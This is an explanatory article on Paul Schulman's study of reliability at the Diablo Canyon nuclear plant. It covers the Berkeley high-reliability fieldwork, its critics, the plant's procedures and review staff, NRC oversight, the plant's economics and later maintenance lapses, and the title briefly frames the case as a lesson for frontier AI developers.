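# Paul Schulman's study of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and its use as a model for AI developers

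## What was the Diablo Canyon study, and how was it done?

"The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability" is a 1993 article in *Administration & Society* by Paul Schulman, a political scientist at Mills College in California. It is a case study of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs on the California coast. In the abstract, Schulman asks whether managers of a hazardous technology should respond to a shrinking margin for error by trying to lock in good performance with rules, fixed authority and fixed job duties. His answer is largely no. At Diablo Canyon, people and departments kept renegotiating how they worked together within the formal rules, and he credits the plant's reliability to the way it managed these changes. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) face a version of the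 same question.

Schulman did the research as part of a team from the University of California, Berkeley. La Porte and Thomas (1993) give the fullest description of the team's fieldwork in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, a draft working paper on how the plant dealt with its regulators. The figures below for the plant and the fieldwork come from that paper unless another source is cited.

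### Normal accidents and the Berkeley reply

The team was responding to an argument the sociologist Charles Perrow made in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow singled out two properties of technical systems, complexity and tight coupling. A complex system has so many parts that more than one is probably faulty at any given time, and the faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part reaches the others quickly, often faster than people can think. An Ohio University page on the book, *Book Review*, quotes Perrow describing the result as interactions that are "not only unexpected, but are incomprehensible for some critical period". Operators who step in during that period may misread the fault and make things worse. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), the theory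 holds that a major accident is almost inevitable in a system with both properties, whatever steps people take to increase safety. Perrow also doubted that one organization could both leave people on the spot free to improvise, as complexity requires, and hold them strictly to central procedure, as tight coupling requires.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of aircraft carriers first published in 1987, the Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) granted that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps attack pilot, Gene Rochlin a physicist by training, and Karlene Roberts a professor of organizational behavior. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, they were puzzled that some organizations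 running such systems failed much less often than the theory had led them to expect. Most of the literature dealt with disasters, so they decided to study ordinary working days instead.

The researchers called their subjects high-reliability organizations (HROs), meaning organizations that run a very hazardous technology at high capacity with very few serious failures. La Porte and Thomas draw on an engineering distinction between hazard, which is the harm a failure would do, and risk, which combines that harm with the probability of the failure. An HRO lowers the probability of failure without changing the hazard. La Porte and Thomas add that high-hazard organizations that fail often are rare because they put themselves out of business.

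The project covered the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and PG&E. Accounts differ on when Diablo Canyon joined the project. Bourrier, a sociologist who has written the project's history, says the team started with PG&E's electric operations and added the nuclear plant later. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, remembers the plant as one of the original three subjects, and recalls that managers from all three met for a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and agreed that they faced the same challenges. Either way, the researchers picked organizations that already had good records. Bourrier says explicitly that they decided in advance which organizations counted as HROs and never meant to test a large sample to see which ones qualified.

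### The plant in 1989

Diablo Canyon stands at the end of a seven-mile road, about 200 miles south of PG&E's San Francisco headquarters. Each of its two reactors produced about 1,100 megawatts, more than any other generating unit the company owned. About 1,100 people worked there regularly, and another 400 belonged to a nuclear construction group. During an outage, a planned shutdown of a reactor for refuelling and maintenance, more than 400 contractors joined them, and the total on site could reach about 2,000.

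Before it started up, the plant went through what La Porte and Thomas call a very rocky first decade of controversy. Police made nearly two thousand arrests during two weeks of protest in 1981, according to Valdosta State University's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant*. According to a UConn Library blog post, PG&E had also used the wrong blueprints when it installed key earthquake supports, and a whistleblower recalled that his colleagues thought he was nitpicking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted an operating licence in November 1984.

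Five years later the plant had a reputation, in the industry and at the NRC, as one of the most productive and best run in the country. Unit 1 had just set an industry record of nearly 400 days of continuous operation, and Unit 2 later passed 490 days, a record for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Over two years the two units averaged about 90 percent of capacity, compared with an industry average of 58 percent. Managers and staff were proud of this performance and worried about whether they could keep it up.

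Among the organizations in the project, La Porte and Thomas judged Diablo Canyon's reliability work the most intense, with the aircraft carriers close behind. The carriers relied on crews who had spent little time together and followed fairly stable, simple standard procedures. At the power plant, many people had worked side by side for years and had adjusted to one another's skills and personal styles in ways not shown on any chart. Schulman's article is about this kind of adjustment, which takes long observation to see.

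### The fieldwork

The team arrived in early autumn 1989. La Porte and Thomas report six months on site and more than 100 person-days of observation, while their technical appendix dates most of the data to the ten months from September 1989 to June 1990. The team worked in short visits, with two or three researchers usually coming down from Berkeley for two to four days at a time. The senior members passed the training and tests for unescorted access to the plant's secure areas and could move around the plant almost freely.

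La Porte studied administration and the response to regulation, Roberts ran the surveys of culture and commitment, and Rochlin followed the reactor operators with a junior researcher, Alexandra Suchard. Schulman studied maintenance and the organization of outages. Sonja Haber and Daniel Metlay of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran a parallel study of data-collection methods. Brookhaven funded the research under a contract, and the National Science Foundation provided a grant. La Porte and Thomas list no money from PG&E, which provided access to the plant.

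The evidence came in four forms:

- Documents, including operating manuals, daily status reports and the plant's own reports of rule violations.
- Interviews with over 100 people, some of them several times, from most parts of the plant except security. About 30 worked wholly or partly in inspection and review. There were also 20 exit interviews with senior staff, and talks with a dozen people in the San Francisco offices for regulatory and safety affairs.
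- Observation of meetings and routine work: the plant manager's Friday staff meeting, shift changes in the control room, maintenance planning, the outage control center, reviews of possible violations, and the briefings that outside inspectors gave as they left.
- A paper survey of about 550 employees, covering between half and all of each group sampled in operations, maintenance, engineering and support. About 80 percent replied, or roughly 440 people.

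That is a high response rate for a workplace survey, and the survey reached well beyond the managers who had given the researchers access. But Roberts, who ran it, writes, looking back on the whole project, that the team realized early on that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value where they had no earlier research to guide their questions. By her account, the findings come mainly from watching people work.

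The researchers' visits began, at the plant's suggestion, with a day-long emergency exercise involving some 600 people from the plant and the surrounding community. The researchers watched from nearly all the important posts. The script called for radioactive steam to escape and drift toward a populated area, and its writers had to combine some very unlikely failures to make that happen. The operators were disgusted because the exercise kept them from solving the problems too early. The exercise was staged in front of official evaluators, so it is weaker evidence of everyday habits than what the researchers observed afterward.

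Shortly afterwards the plant shut down Unit 1 to refuel it and met its goal of cutting the outage from about 90 days to about 70. A second outage followed on Unit 2, which crews finished in 58 days against a target of 62. The researchers ended most of their fieldwork halfway through the second outage. The plant also had three trips during the six months, two on Unit 1 and one on Unit 2. A trip is an unplanned shutdown or cut in power, so nobody could stage one for visitors. An automatic system can trigger a trip, but more usually an operator does so after seeing something potentially unsafe.

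The outages matter most for Schulman's article because they were his part of the work. A plant's departments also put the most pressure on one another during outages. Crews must carry out hundreds of tightly scheduled jobs while keeping their radiation doses low, and some cooling functions must stay available throughout. Bourrier (1996) reports in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* that Schulman described the scheduled outage as one of the most difficult exercises a nuclear plant goes through.

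### What one successful plant can show

La Porte and Thomas say plainly that they do not claim Diablo Canyon is representative. It belonged to one of some 70 utilities running about 110 reactors in the United States, and the team had studied no other nuclear plant. Citing a standard work on case-study method, they argue that researchers should generalize from a case to a theory, not to other cases. Much of the literature on regulation assumed that firms do as little as they can to satisfy an inspector. One plant that systematically holds itself to stricter standards than its regulator requires is enough to show that this assumption does not always hold.

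The defence works against any theory about what always or never happens, but it is weaker against Perrow, who did not predict that a given plant would fail by a given date. A plant with a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident every year, which would be an appalling rate, would still have about a 77 percent chance of getting through its first five years without one. Diablo Canyon's clean record in 1989 was about that long, so we cannot tell from it whether the plant had excellent defences or had been lucky.

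Long production runs don't measure safety directly either. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both Perrow's school and the Berkeley group for blurring the difference between reliability and safety. The difference matters because an operator who shuts a reactor down on a reasonable suspicion ends a record run but may have done the safe thing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in a companion paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, that the Berkeley conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

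The Berkeley researchers replied, in effect, that they had never offered the record as proof. Rochlin regretted the label "high reliability" because it implied that the group had measured its subjects against an absolute and static standard. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking". La Porte denied that the project competed with Perrow's theory and described it as a follow-up. According to Bourrier, the unusual thing the group found was a habit of constantly doubting whether existing practices would remain good enough. This reply is fair, but it leaves the group with a well-documented account of how people worked at a plant with a good record, and without grounds for saying that this way of working produced the record.

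It would have helped to study a badly run nuclear plant in the same way. The team looked at a PG&E fossil-fuel plant and found far fewer inspection and review units there, but a difference in technology could explain that as easily as a difference in quality. Roberts concedes that most HRO research "selects on the dependent variable", meaning researchers choose organizations because they are reliable and then look for what they have in common. A study designed this way cannot show whether struggling plants also held long review meetings and argued over schedules. Perrow's evidence has the opposite fault, since it relies heavily on systems that had already failed.

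Perrow also charged that the researchers had got too close to the people they studied and lost their objectivity. Bourrier treats the closeness as a normal part of ethnography, but adds that the group seldom explained its methods, which makes the charge hard to settle. The appendix to the Diablo Canyon working paper explains the methods better than most of the group's papers do. La Porte and Thomas thank Perrow for comments on an earlier draft.

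Roberts herself names two further limits. The researchers knew little about how their subjects had worked in the past, so they could not easily tell a practice that mattered from one that had outlived its purpose. She illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an army gun crew in which one man always stood aside with his fist clenched. A veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. The researchers also studied particular units but not the larger organizations they belonged to. Roberts lists PG&E's gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, among later failures of reliability, so whatever protected the reactors evidently did not extend to the whole company.

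The best check on this single case is Bourrier's study of maintenance at two American nuclear plants, A1 and A2, in 1992 and 1993. She judged both highly reliable. A1 had a planning center of almost 100 people, prepared each outage for eighteen months and froze the schedule four months ahead. A2 had 37 planners and no detailed long-term outage plan, treated an outage as "business as usual", and left foremen to start changes to maintenance procedures themselves, subject to management's approval. Bourrier does not name the plants, but A1 is probably Diablo Canyon, because she has said elsewhere that she did fieldwork there and A1's "High Impact Teams" for outage work also appear in La Porte and Thomas's appendix. If so, another plant with a good record did many of the same jobs in nearly the opposite way, and no single arrangement seen at Diablo Canyon can be a requirement for reliability.

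## What did Schulman find about how the plant stayed reliable?

Schulman uses the term "organizational invariance" for trying to secure reliability by fixing rules, authority and job duties so that people do the work the same way every time. This approach is attractive at a nuclear plant because written procedures preserve lessons from earlier mistakes, new employees can follow them, and inspectors can check the work against them.

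In his abstract, Schulman instead attributes the plant's reliability to the management of fluctuations in people's jobs and in relations between departments. Bourrier's bibliography lists the article under a more direct title, "Reliability Through Fluctuation".

### Why fixed rules run out

Invariance protects a plant only against conditions that somebody has foreseen. Bourrier explains that it is dangerous for maintenance crews to follow a procedure blindly, because it may contain a mistake, but also risky to depart from it, because the regulator demands compliance and the procedure is usually the best guide to a tricky job. La Porte and Thomas point out that when an engineering drawing does not match the equipment, engineers and mechanics can likewise create new problems while believing they are doing the right thing. Following the drawing more strictly would not help, since every crew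 would then make the same wrong repair.

During outages, crews open equipment to inspect it and often find damage that nobody had scheduled for repair. Someone must then decide whether to fit the repair in or leave it for the next outage. A rule written a year earlier can't settle this, because the decision depends on which cooling systems have to stay available, what spare parts are in stock and how much radiation the qualified workers have already received.

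Organizations cope with surprises by keeping something in reserve, which organization theorists call slack. Researchers who draw on Schulman's article credit it with distinguishing three kinds. Resource slack is spare time, staff, money or equipment, such as an engineer who is free to check a stuck valve. Control slack is discretion. For example, a radiation protection technician at Diablo Canyon who saw a dangerous practice could halt refuelling work immediately. Conceptual slack is differing views within the organization about how its technology works and could fail.

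Conceptual slack is the least familiar of these, because managers usually treat such disagreement as a problem to clear up. Suppose a pump keeps setting off its vibration alarm. The mechanics blame a worn bearing, the engineers suspect the pipework, and the operators have noticed that the alarm sounds only when they run the pump in an unusual combination with others. If managers accept the mechanics' view at once, they will replace the bearing and stop investigating, even though the fault may lie elsewhere. Continuing to consider all three explanations takes time and causes some bad temper, but it gives the plant more chances of finding the real cause.

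The phrase "negotiated order" in Schulman's title comes from the sociologist Anselm Strauss and his colleagues, who studied psychiatric hospitals in the 1960s and found that staff kept working out among themselves what the formal rules left open. At a nuclear plant, the sharpest bargaining is between operations and maintenance. Shift supervisors in operations must authorize every job on the equipment and are legally responsible for releasing the equipment to maintenance crews. Bourrier found friction over this at every plant she studied. A maintenance superintendent at plant A2, the more flexible of her two American plants, said of the operators that "every time we want to do something, it means a disturbance to them".

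This friction helps show how fluctuation can protect slack. If maintenance won the argument permanently, the schedule would use up the spare time and nobody would have to listen to the operators' doubts, while if operations won, worn equipment would stay in service. Reopening the question repeatedly preserves both points of view, and managers have to keep the swings within bounds.

It is hard to know which fluctuations are good. In her history of the Berkeley project, Bourrier asks how anyone can tell good adjustments in the field from bad ones, and leaves the question open. Leveson and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident, but have also frequently caused losses that would not otherwise have occurred. The information needed to tell the two cases apart is usually available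 only afterward.

### A plant with 4,500 procedures

Diablo Canyon often dealt with this difficulty by turning adjustments into new procedures. La Porte and Thomas cite Schulman's article for a count of more than 4,500 administrative and technical procedures across the plant and the nuclear department it reported to in San Francisco. The total was growing by about 10 percent a year, or more than one procedure a day. A senior engineer told the researchers, "We are about 80 percent of the way toward totally proceduralizing this system."

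This looks very much like the invariance that Schulman says did not make the plant reliable. La Porte and Thomas saw the resemblance. They describe an ambition to analyze everything in detail and write it into required procedures, on the theory that complete knowledge would prevent failure. They also ask whether the plant was restricting itself so tightly that it risked unpleasant surprises.

La Porte and Thomas answer "Perhaps not", because the staff did not trust the procedures they were writing. People at the plant assumed that every procedure had a potential flaw and that complacency was dangerous. "If it seems right, we get nervous," one of them said. They even distrusted their own methods for finding flaws. La Porte and Thomas limit this praise to "at least this analyst generation", and they wonder whether the next generation would remember why so much watchfulness was necessary.

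The technical review groups gave staff a regular way to act on their distrust. The plant convened about 130 of these groups a year, when an inspection or a repair turned up a problem. Each group drew people from whichever parts of the plant the problem affected and looked for its root cause, which could lie in the equipment or in the procedure itself. The researchers found no rule for when an inquiry should stop, and no subject that was off limits. Staff gained prestige for good analysis even when it led to a procedure that restricted the operators, or to a report to the NRC that the plant had broken a rule.

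Seen this way, a procedure at Diablo Canyon recorded the outcome of the last argument, and people expected to reopen it. A rulebook that grows by a tenth each year is not fixed, but the count does not show how many procedures the plant rewrote or withdrew. If it mostly added new ones, mechanics and operators had more rules to follow each year and less discretion (control slack), while the freedom to question how the plant worked (conceptual slack) survived mainly among people in the review groups.

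### From one plant to "collective mindfulness"

The staff's distrust of their own knowledge is the most widely known part of the case, largely because of a 1999 paper by the organizational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Weick had worked with the Berkeley group. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, an online summary of the paper, earlier Berkeley work had cataloged the conditions found in reliable organizations. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld instead examined what people in these organizations do, moment to moment, to stop small errors from building into a catastrophe. Their answer was "collective mindfulness", a detailed shared awareness of what is going on, combined with the capacity to act on it.

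Five processes are supposed to produce this state:

- Preoccupation with failure, which means treating any lapse or near miss as a sign of the health of the whole system, and treating success as a source of complacency.
- Reluctance to simplify, which is where the authors put conceptual slack. People keep several analyses of a problem going and double-check one another instead of deferring.
- Sensitivity to operations, or keeping a shared picture of what is happening at the moment.
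- Commitment to resilience, or the ability to contain and recover from surprises that nobody anticipated.
- Underspecification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

*Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe's 2001 book *Managing the Unexpected*, uses Diablo Canyon to illustrate the reluctance to simplify. People at the plant reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced all the ways it could fail, and had not yet deduced them all either. A good record and careful analysis could therefore both leave some of those ways undiscovered. This also undercuts the engineer's estimate of 80 percent, because the total number of ways the plant could fail is unknown. Weick (2007) later warned that expectations can get people into trouble,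 which applies to procedures because they are written expectations.

The 1999 paper also goes well beyond what the Diablo Canyon fieldwork could establish. According to The Field Guide, the paper argues that mindfulness counteracts the dangers Perrow described by helping people understand complexity and by loosening tight coupling. It cites an engineer whose employer sent champagne after he admitted a costly error, a sailor commended for reporting a lost tool that grounded all the aircraft, and a study in which better-led nursing units reported more errors. These are good examples of people feeling free to report mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a habit of reporting can change how quickly trouble spreads through a reactor.

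People have since used the five processes independently of the original research. Bourrier writes that the Berkeley researchers wanted others to extend their list of characteristics, but that readers turned it into minimum conditions for success. The researchers had deliberately given no recommendations. Of the five processes, deference to expertise has a particularly doubtful link to Diablo Canyon, as Bourrier's own fieldwork suggests.

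### Two reliable plants with opposite rules

If Bourrier's plant A1 is Diablo Canyon, her comparison fits poorly with Schulman's findings, because A1 was the plant where people had less freedom to adjust.

At A1, according to Bourrier, when a worker found that a step in a procedure could not be done, only a section engineer could change it, and both the engineer and the foreman had to sign the change. At A2, the foreman wrote the change with the crew, and the committee of senior managers that approved changes to safety equipment met every morning, or at other times if a job was waiting.

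The two plants also checked finished work differently. A1 generally used outside contractors as quality inspectors, who also advised crews that got stuck. At A2, each foreman asked for a volunteer from the plant's own technicians to inspect for a week. The volunteer reported to the head of quality control instead of the foreman. Bourrier did not find that A2's technicians went easy on their colleagues. The technicians told her that nobody could hide bad work from people who knew the plant so well.

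Bourrier concluded that A2 came closer than A1 to the mix of central control and local freedom that the Berkeley group had described. So the plant on which Schulman apparently based his case for fluctuation was, two or three years later, the more invariant of the two.

The plant may have become stricter after Schulman left, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Berkeley researchers had already sat in on meetings of its High Impact Teams, which prepared each block of outage work in advance. A better explanation is that A1 negotiated earlier. Bourrier describes its frozen outage schedule as a "negotiated social contract" that departments reached after months of argument. Managers discouraged even good last-minute ideas, because accepting one would have reopened all the other bargains.

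A1 also differed in its reserves, relying on spare engineers where A2 relied on the discretion of its foremen and crews. During an outage, A1 had as many section engineers as foremen, and the engineers worked in the foremen's offices, so crews usually got quick decisions on procedures. Bourrier judged that without this help, A1's resistance to change could have put the whole outage at risk.

At a French plant that Bourrier had studied earlier, managers recognized workers' skill only tacitly, by leaving gaps in the procedures. Workers filled the gaps to show their competence and keep some independence. This plant also had an impressive safety record.

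The comparison is still consistent with a narrower version of Schulman's claim. A plant seems to need some way to renegotiate the work and some reserve for when the plan fails. But it does not need to give the workers doing the job control of either, and it can combine both with quite rigid authority. Schulman's contrast between invariance and fluctuation is too sharp to describe A1, where people bargained hard for months and then enforced the result almost as law. Like the Berkeley group, though, Bourrier had no badly run plant to compare with the good ones.

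### Reliable or safe?

These findings concern reliability, which Leveson and colleagues, who approach accidents as engineers, distinguish from safety. They define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. They note that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a very high calculated reliability, with an average of 10,000 years between failures.

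Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would indicate a landing, so the software responded by shutting the engines down. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

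This is a serious problem for an organization that relies on finding root causes, because in such an accident no part has failed. Every department at a nuclear plant could follow its procedures perfectly and still contribute to a disaster. Schulman's idea of conceptual slack offers a partial defence. The lander's flaw was a mismatch between two groups' understandings of the same machine, and people are most likely to find such a flaw when they have to argue over their different understandings, as they can in a technical review group. However, Diablo Canyon convened its groups after a problem had been discovered, and there may be no sign of a dangerous interaction before the accident.

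Leveson and colleagues also think that HRO researchers trust front-line judgment too much. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but they point out that this authority covers only the decision to abort, which is almost always safe. They say any other decision requires knowledge of the whole system.

Diablo Canyon holds up fairly well against this criticism. The radiation protection technician who halts a job and the operator who trips a reactor are both putting the plant in a safer state, although even a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling. A shift supervisor who knows the condition of the whole plant makes the more dangerous decision to release equipment for repair. Leveson and colleagues say that, according to HRO theory, bureaucratic rules stifle expert knowledge, but that view poorly describes a plant with 4,500 procedures.

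Leveson and colleagues make a stronger argument when they quote La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini, who wrote in 1991 that people in HROs have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Leveson's group replies that standard safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily when people know that much, and that the hard cases are systems nobody fully understands. The two reminders at Diablo Canyon imply that its staff saw the plant as one of the hard cases. The Berkeley group never quite settled whether people in HROs understand their systems as fully as La Porte and Consolini wrote.

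Schulman's later work partly answers the objection about safety. In an article written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Schulman (2021) treats the possibility of error as a major organizing principle in managing hazardous systems. An HRO cannot eliminate uncertainty, so it identifies the errors that could lead to the events it dreads most and puts preventing them ahead of efficiency and short-term service. A plant that works this way will give up a record run to avoid one of these errors, as Leveson and colleagues want. It can also be strict about these errors while leaving the rest of its work open to negotiation, which describes Diablo Canyon better than a simple choice between invariance and fluctuation does. But the approach depends on knowing which errors to prevent. Although everyone at a nuclear plant can name the event they dread, a large release of radiation, the staff at Diablo Canyon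 said they had not worked out every way it could happen.

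## What did inspectors, review staff and money contribute?

More than a tenth of Diablo Canyon's regular workforce inspected, audited or reviewed other people's work. Federal inspectors had an office in the main administration building. An agreement with the state made each day of operation very valuable to the company. La Porte and Thomas, not Schulman, studied these arrangements. They call the plant's own inspection and error-finding work "quality enhancement" because much of it went beyond what the NRC required.

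### The review staff

La Porte and Thomas counted 140 to 150 quality enhancement positions, about 125 of them on site. The largest group, quality control, had 36 people who inspected critical maintenance jobs. Another 25, including six consultants, worked in quality assurance, which audited the inspectors and judged whether the procedures were adequate. Smaller groups checked documents against the equipment, tested the water chemistry and handled formal reports to the NRC.

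These groups reported to at least four levels of management. Radiation protection reported to the assistant plant manager for operations, and quality control to the plant manager. Quality assurance and two other groups worked at the plant but reported to the nuclear department in San Francisco, where other reviewers worked. If a quality control inspector found a bad weld, a plant manager eager to restart a reactor might want to keep it quiet. But quality assurance might find the same weld and tell the senior vice president, so the plant manager would gain little by hiding it.

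The groups also competed. Management could reward a group for finding lapses in a lower-status group that reported through a different chain. If the group then helped to fix the lapses, it gained better access and goodwill. Some groups therefore raced to be first to find a serious error or a weak procedure. Each tended to think itself slightly more competent than the rest and to suspect that the groups above it knew less about running a plant. Employees outside these groups had trouble telling them apart, and one manager said that a chart of all their relationships would be "a big black blob". La Porte and Thomas do not report how many errors the later layers caught that earlier ones had missed, so the benefit of the duplication is unclear.

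Radiation protection staff had the most immediate power. The NRC limited each worker's dose to 5 rems a year, and anyone who exceeded it could lose access to radiation work for the rest of an outage, or for a year. When a technician halted refuelling, it stayed halted until the crew resolved the problem and wrote it up, and nobody could appeal. One staff member called this "sometimes pretty sticky", since a delay could cost the company almost $100,000 an hour. La Porte and Thomas think it plausible that managers would press people to fudge the standards, but describe no case of it.

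### Two inspectors and two thousand people

A resident inspector is an NRC employee stationed permanently at a plant. Diablo Canyon had two, who worked with two clerks near the rooms where managers discussed incidents. Specialist teams of up to 20 joined them for annual inspections. Still, someone at the NRC said, "It's 2 against 2000", counting everyone on site at the busiest times. Two people could not find most of the violations, so the senior resident insisted that the plant find and report its own problems.

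The NRC enforced this demand with penalties. When the plant reported a fault, it had to show quickly that it had analyzed the cause and had a remedy. For the most serious faults, it had 72 hours to do this before the NRC would shut it down. The NRC then reviewed the remedy and decided whether to impose a fine. If the NRC found the fault itself, the penalty could be much larger, because inspectors took this as a sign that self-reporting had broken down.

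In one case, someone discovered an error in an appendix to an engineering drawing seven years after the plant had filed it. The mistake was small, but the NRC imposed a substantial fine and made the plant check all its engineering drawings against the actual equipment. Crews use the drawings to plan repairs and respond to emergencies, and an error that had gone unnoticed for seven years cast doubt on the rest. The case also shows why two inspectors could have so much influence. A concealed fault can be found and penalized for as long as the plant runs, so hiding one can be unwise even if inspectors find few faults in any given year.

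When NRC inspectors arrived, a senior radiation protection manager handed them a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and asked them to check whether his solutions were working. He said they had expected a cover-up and were surprised. Giving them the list was candid and also shrewd, because such a list directs inspectors toward problems the plant already understands.

The resident inspectors seldom needed to give orders. A resident could hold up a restart or an important repair for days or weeks, so when one merely said "I'd hope for ...", engineers and managers thought hard before refusing, even if they considered the change unnecessary. Their attitude was "Better be compliant than right", provided that compliance was costly but not dangerous. They rarely resisted, and only when they believed that the plant's own design was safer or that the NRC's change would reduce safety. According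 to industry folklore, a plant manager who lost a resident's confidence was gone within a year. La Porte and Thomas call this a powerful myth, even if it is not entirely true.

### What a day of power was worth

Each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full power, a figure the researchers heard repeatedly. La Porte and Thomas put the cost of a review position at about $100,000 a year, so the 125 on-site posts cost about $12.5 million a year. That is about five days of one reactor's revenue, so the reviewers roughly paid for themselves if they prevented one five-day shutdown a year. It is also less than 1 percent of what the two reactors would earn in a year at 90 percent of capacity.

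Until shortly before the study, engineers could get money for almost anything they could justify technically. Managers at all levels told a story about a senior vice president who noticed shabby toilets in the operators' ready room and demanded the best operators' toilets in the industry. La Porte and Thomas suspect the story is apocryphal, but managers told it to explain how the company spent money.

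Under ordinary regulation, a utility's customers repay its investment in a plant with a profit of about 10 percent. Under Diablo Canyon's new agreement with the state, PG&E received a set price for every unit of electricity the plant produced and paid all the operating costs itself, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 88-12-083* (1988), which approved the agreement. A guaranteed minimum, which the company would have to repay, protected it if output fell below 36 percent of capacity. These terms differ from La Porte and Thomas's description, in which the company kept the revenue it earned above 58 percent of capacity.

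The 58 percent was the plant's assumed average output over the 28-year agreement. State officials had argued that PG&E wasted $4.4 billion of the plant's $5.5 billion construction cost. They estimated that, at 58 percent, the new prices would in effect deny the company $2 billion of that cost. Each additional percentage point was worth about $100 million to PG&E, so a lifetime average of about 78 percent would have cancelled the penalty, and the plant was already running well above that.

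Opponents told the CPUC that this arrangement would tempt PG&E to neglect safety for profit. The commission thought the opposite more likely, because PG&E would bear the cost if a safety violation shut the plant down. That argument is good for faults that inspectors will notice or that soon stop a reactor, but much weaker for slow deterioration that may go unnoticed for years. The agreement also created a three-person safety committee, which opponents called a sham without enforcement powers. The committee still visits the plant and publishes annual reports, according to the CPUC.

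The same revenue that made careful checking affordable also created pressure to finish outages quickly. La Porte and Thomas estimate that the shorter Unit 1 outage was worth about $40 million a year, more than three times the cost of the on-site review staff. They do not say whether crews made more mistakes in the shorter outages.

### Culture or coercion?

La Porte and Thomas sort companies' responses to regulation into four types. The type depends on how strongly the regulator can compel the company, and on whether the company finds the regulator's idea of safe operation too severe or believes it can do as well or better on its own.

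| | Company finds the rules too severe | Company shares the aim or thinks it can do better |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator has weak powers** | Evasion, or winning over the regulator | Responsiveness: the company complies willingly |
| **Regulator has strong powers** | Resistance | Quality enhancement: the company adds stricter rules of its own |

They place Diablo Canyon in the last group. They defined that group from what they saw there, so the plant illustrates the scheme but does not test it. Because the plant had both a powerful regulator and confident engineers, it cannot show how either would have worked alone.

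La Porte and Thomas lean toward culture as the explanation for the plant's compliance. Engineers there treated regulations as "part of nature" and took pride in following them well, and the NRC rarely used its harshest powers. La Porte and Thomas argue that too much emphasis on the NRC's "hammer" hides how professional the review work had become. But they concede that the resident inspector's informal power might explain a good deal of the compliance. Employees told them that the inspectors were a pain, "but we do things that we might not if they weren't here".

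The Brookhaven team's survey offers some support for the cultural explanation. *Influence of Organizational Factors on Safety* (Haber, Metlay and Crouch, 1990) reports replies from 516 of 615 employees at an unnamed nuclear plant, almost certainly Diablo Canyon, that the team studied with the Berkeley group. Departments differed in how hazardous they thought their jobs were, but all gave the same high rating to attention to safety. Haber, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability* (1991) that this suggests a "pervasive and homogeneous safety culture". At a fossil-fuel plant, by contrast, they found that views on safety differed between levels of the organization. But constant inspection also gives employees a strong reason to say that safety matters.

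Coercion may also have produced the culture. La Porte and Thomas cite earlier research by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that tough enforcement leads large companies to hire compliance experts, who then gain authority and change how other managers think. This process had gone further at Diablo Canyon, where senior managers promoted the same outlook themselves. This account fits the evidence better than culture or coercion alone. If it is right, the habits might outlast the pressure for a while, but a few months in 1989 and 1990 were too short to show how long.

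### The plant since the study

La Porte and Thomas doubted that the pattern would last, because budgets were already tightening and the people who had learned their work in the industry's early years were nearing retirement. They feared that cost savings would have surprising effects on the conditions that made such watchfulness possible.

Money became tighter when the state cut the plant's price over three years under a 1995 revision of the agreement (CPUC 1998). CPUC (1997) then set that year's price at 3.26 cents per kilowatt-hour and handled construction costs separately. One reactor's earlier revenue of $2.4 million a day works out to about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the 1997 price, 125 review positions at their 1989 cost would have taken about two weeks of one reactor's revenue instead of five days. But saving a day in an outage was also worth less, so there was less reason to hurry.

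In 2016 PG&E announced that it would close the plant by 2025. Lyman (2022) writes in *The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant* that the company then indefinitely postponed extensive inspections and equipment upgrades. La Porte and Thomas had worried about this sort of saving, although a plant with nine years left needs fewer upgrades. After the state decided to keep the plant open longer, reviewers looked for deferred maintenance and reported in PG&E's *Senate Bill 846 Independent Review Team Report* that they found no delayed repairs that put safe operation at risk.

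The clearest lapse on record emerged in July 2020, when an operator noticed water dripping from a pipe in Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply for cooling the reactor. Damaged insulation had trapped moisture for a long time, and corrosion had made a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide. PG&E had received industry warnings about this kind of corrosion in 2009 and 2010 but had not recognized that the system was vulnerable. The inspectors also missed the problem, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022). Three months before the leak, they had reported a complete inspection of the system on both units. Door records showed that they spent about 5 hours on it instead of the recommended 12 and never entered the area where the pipe later leaked.

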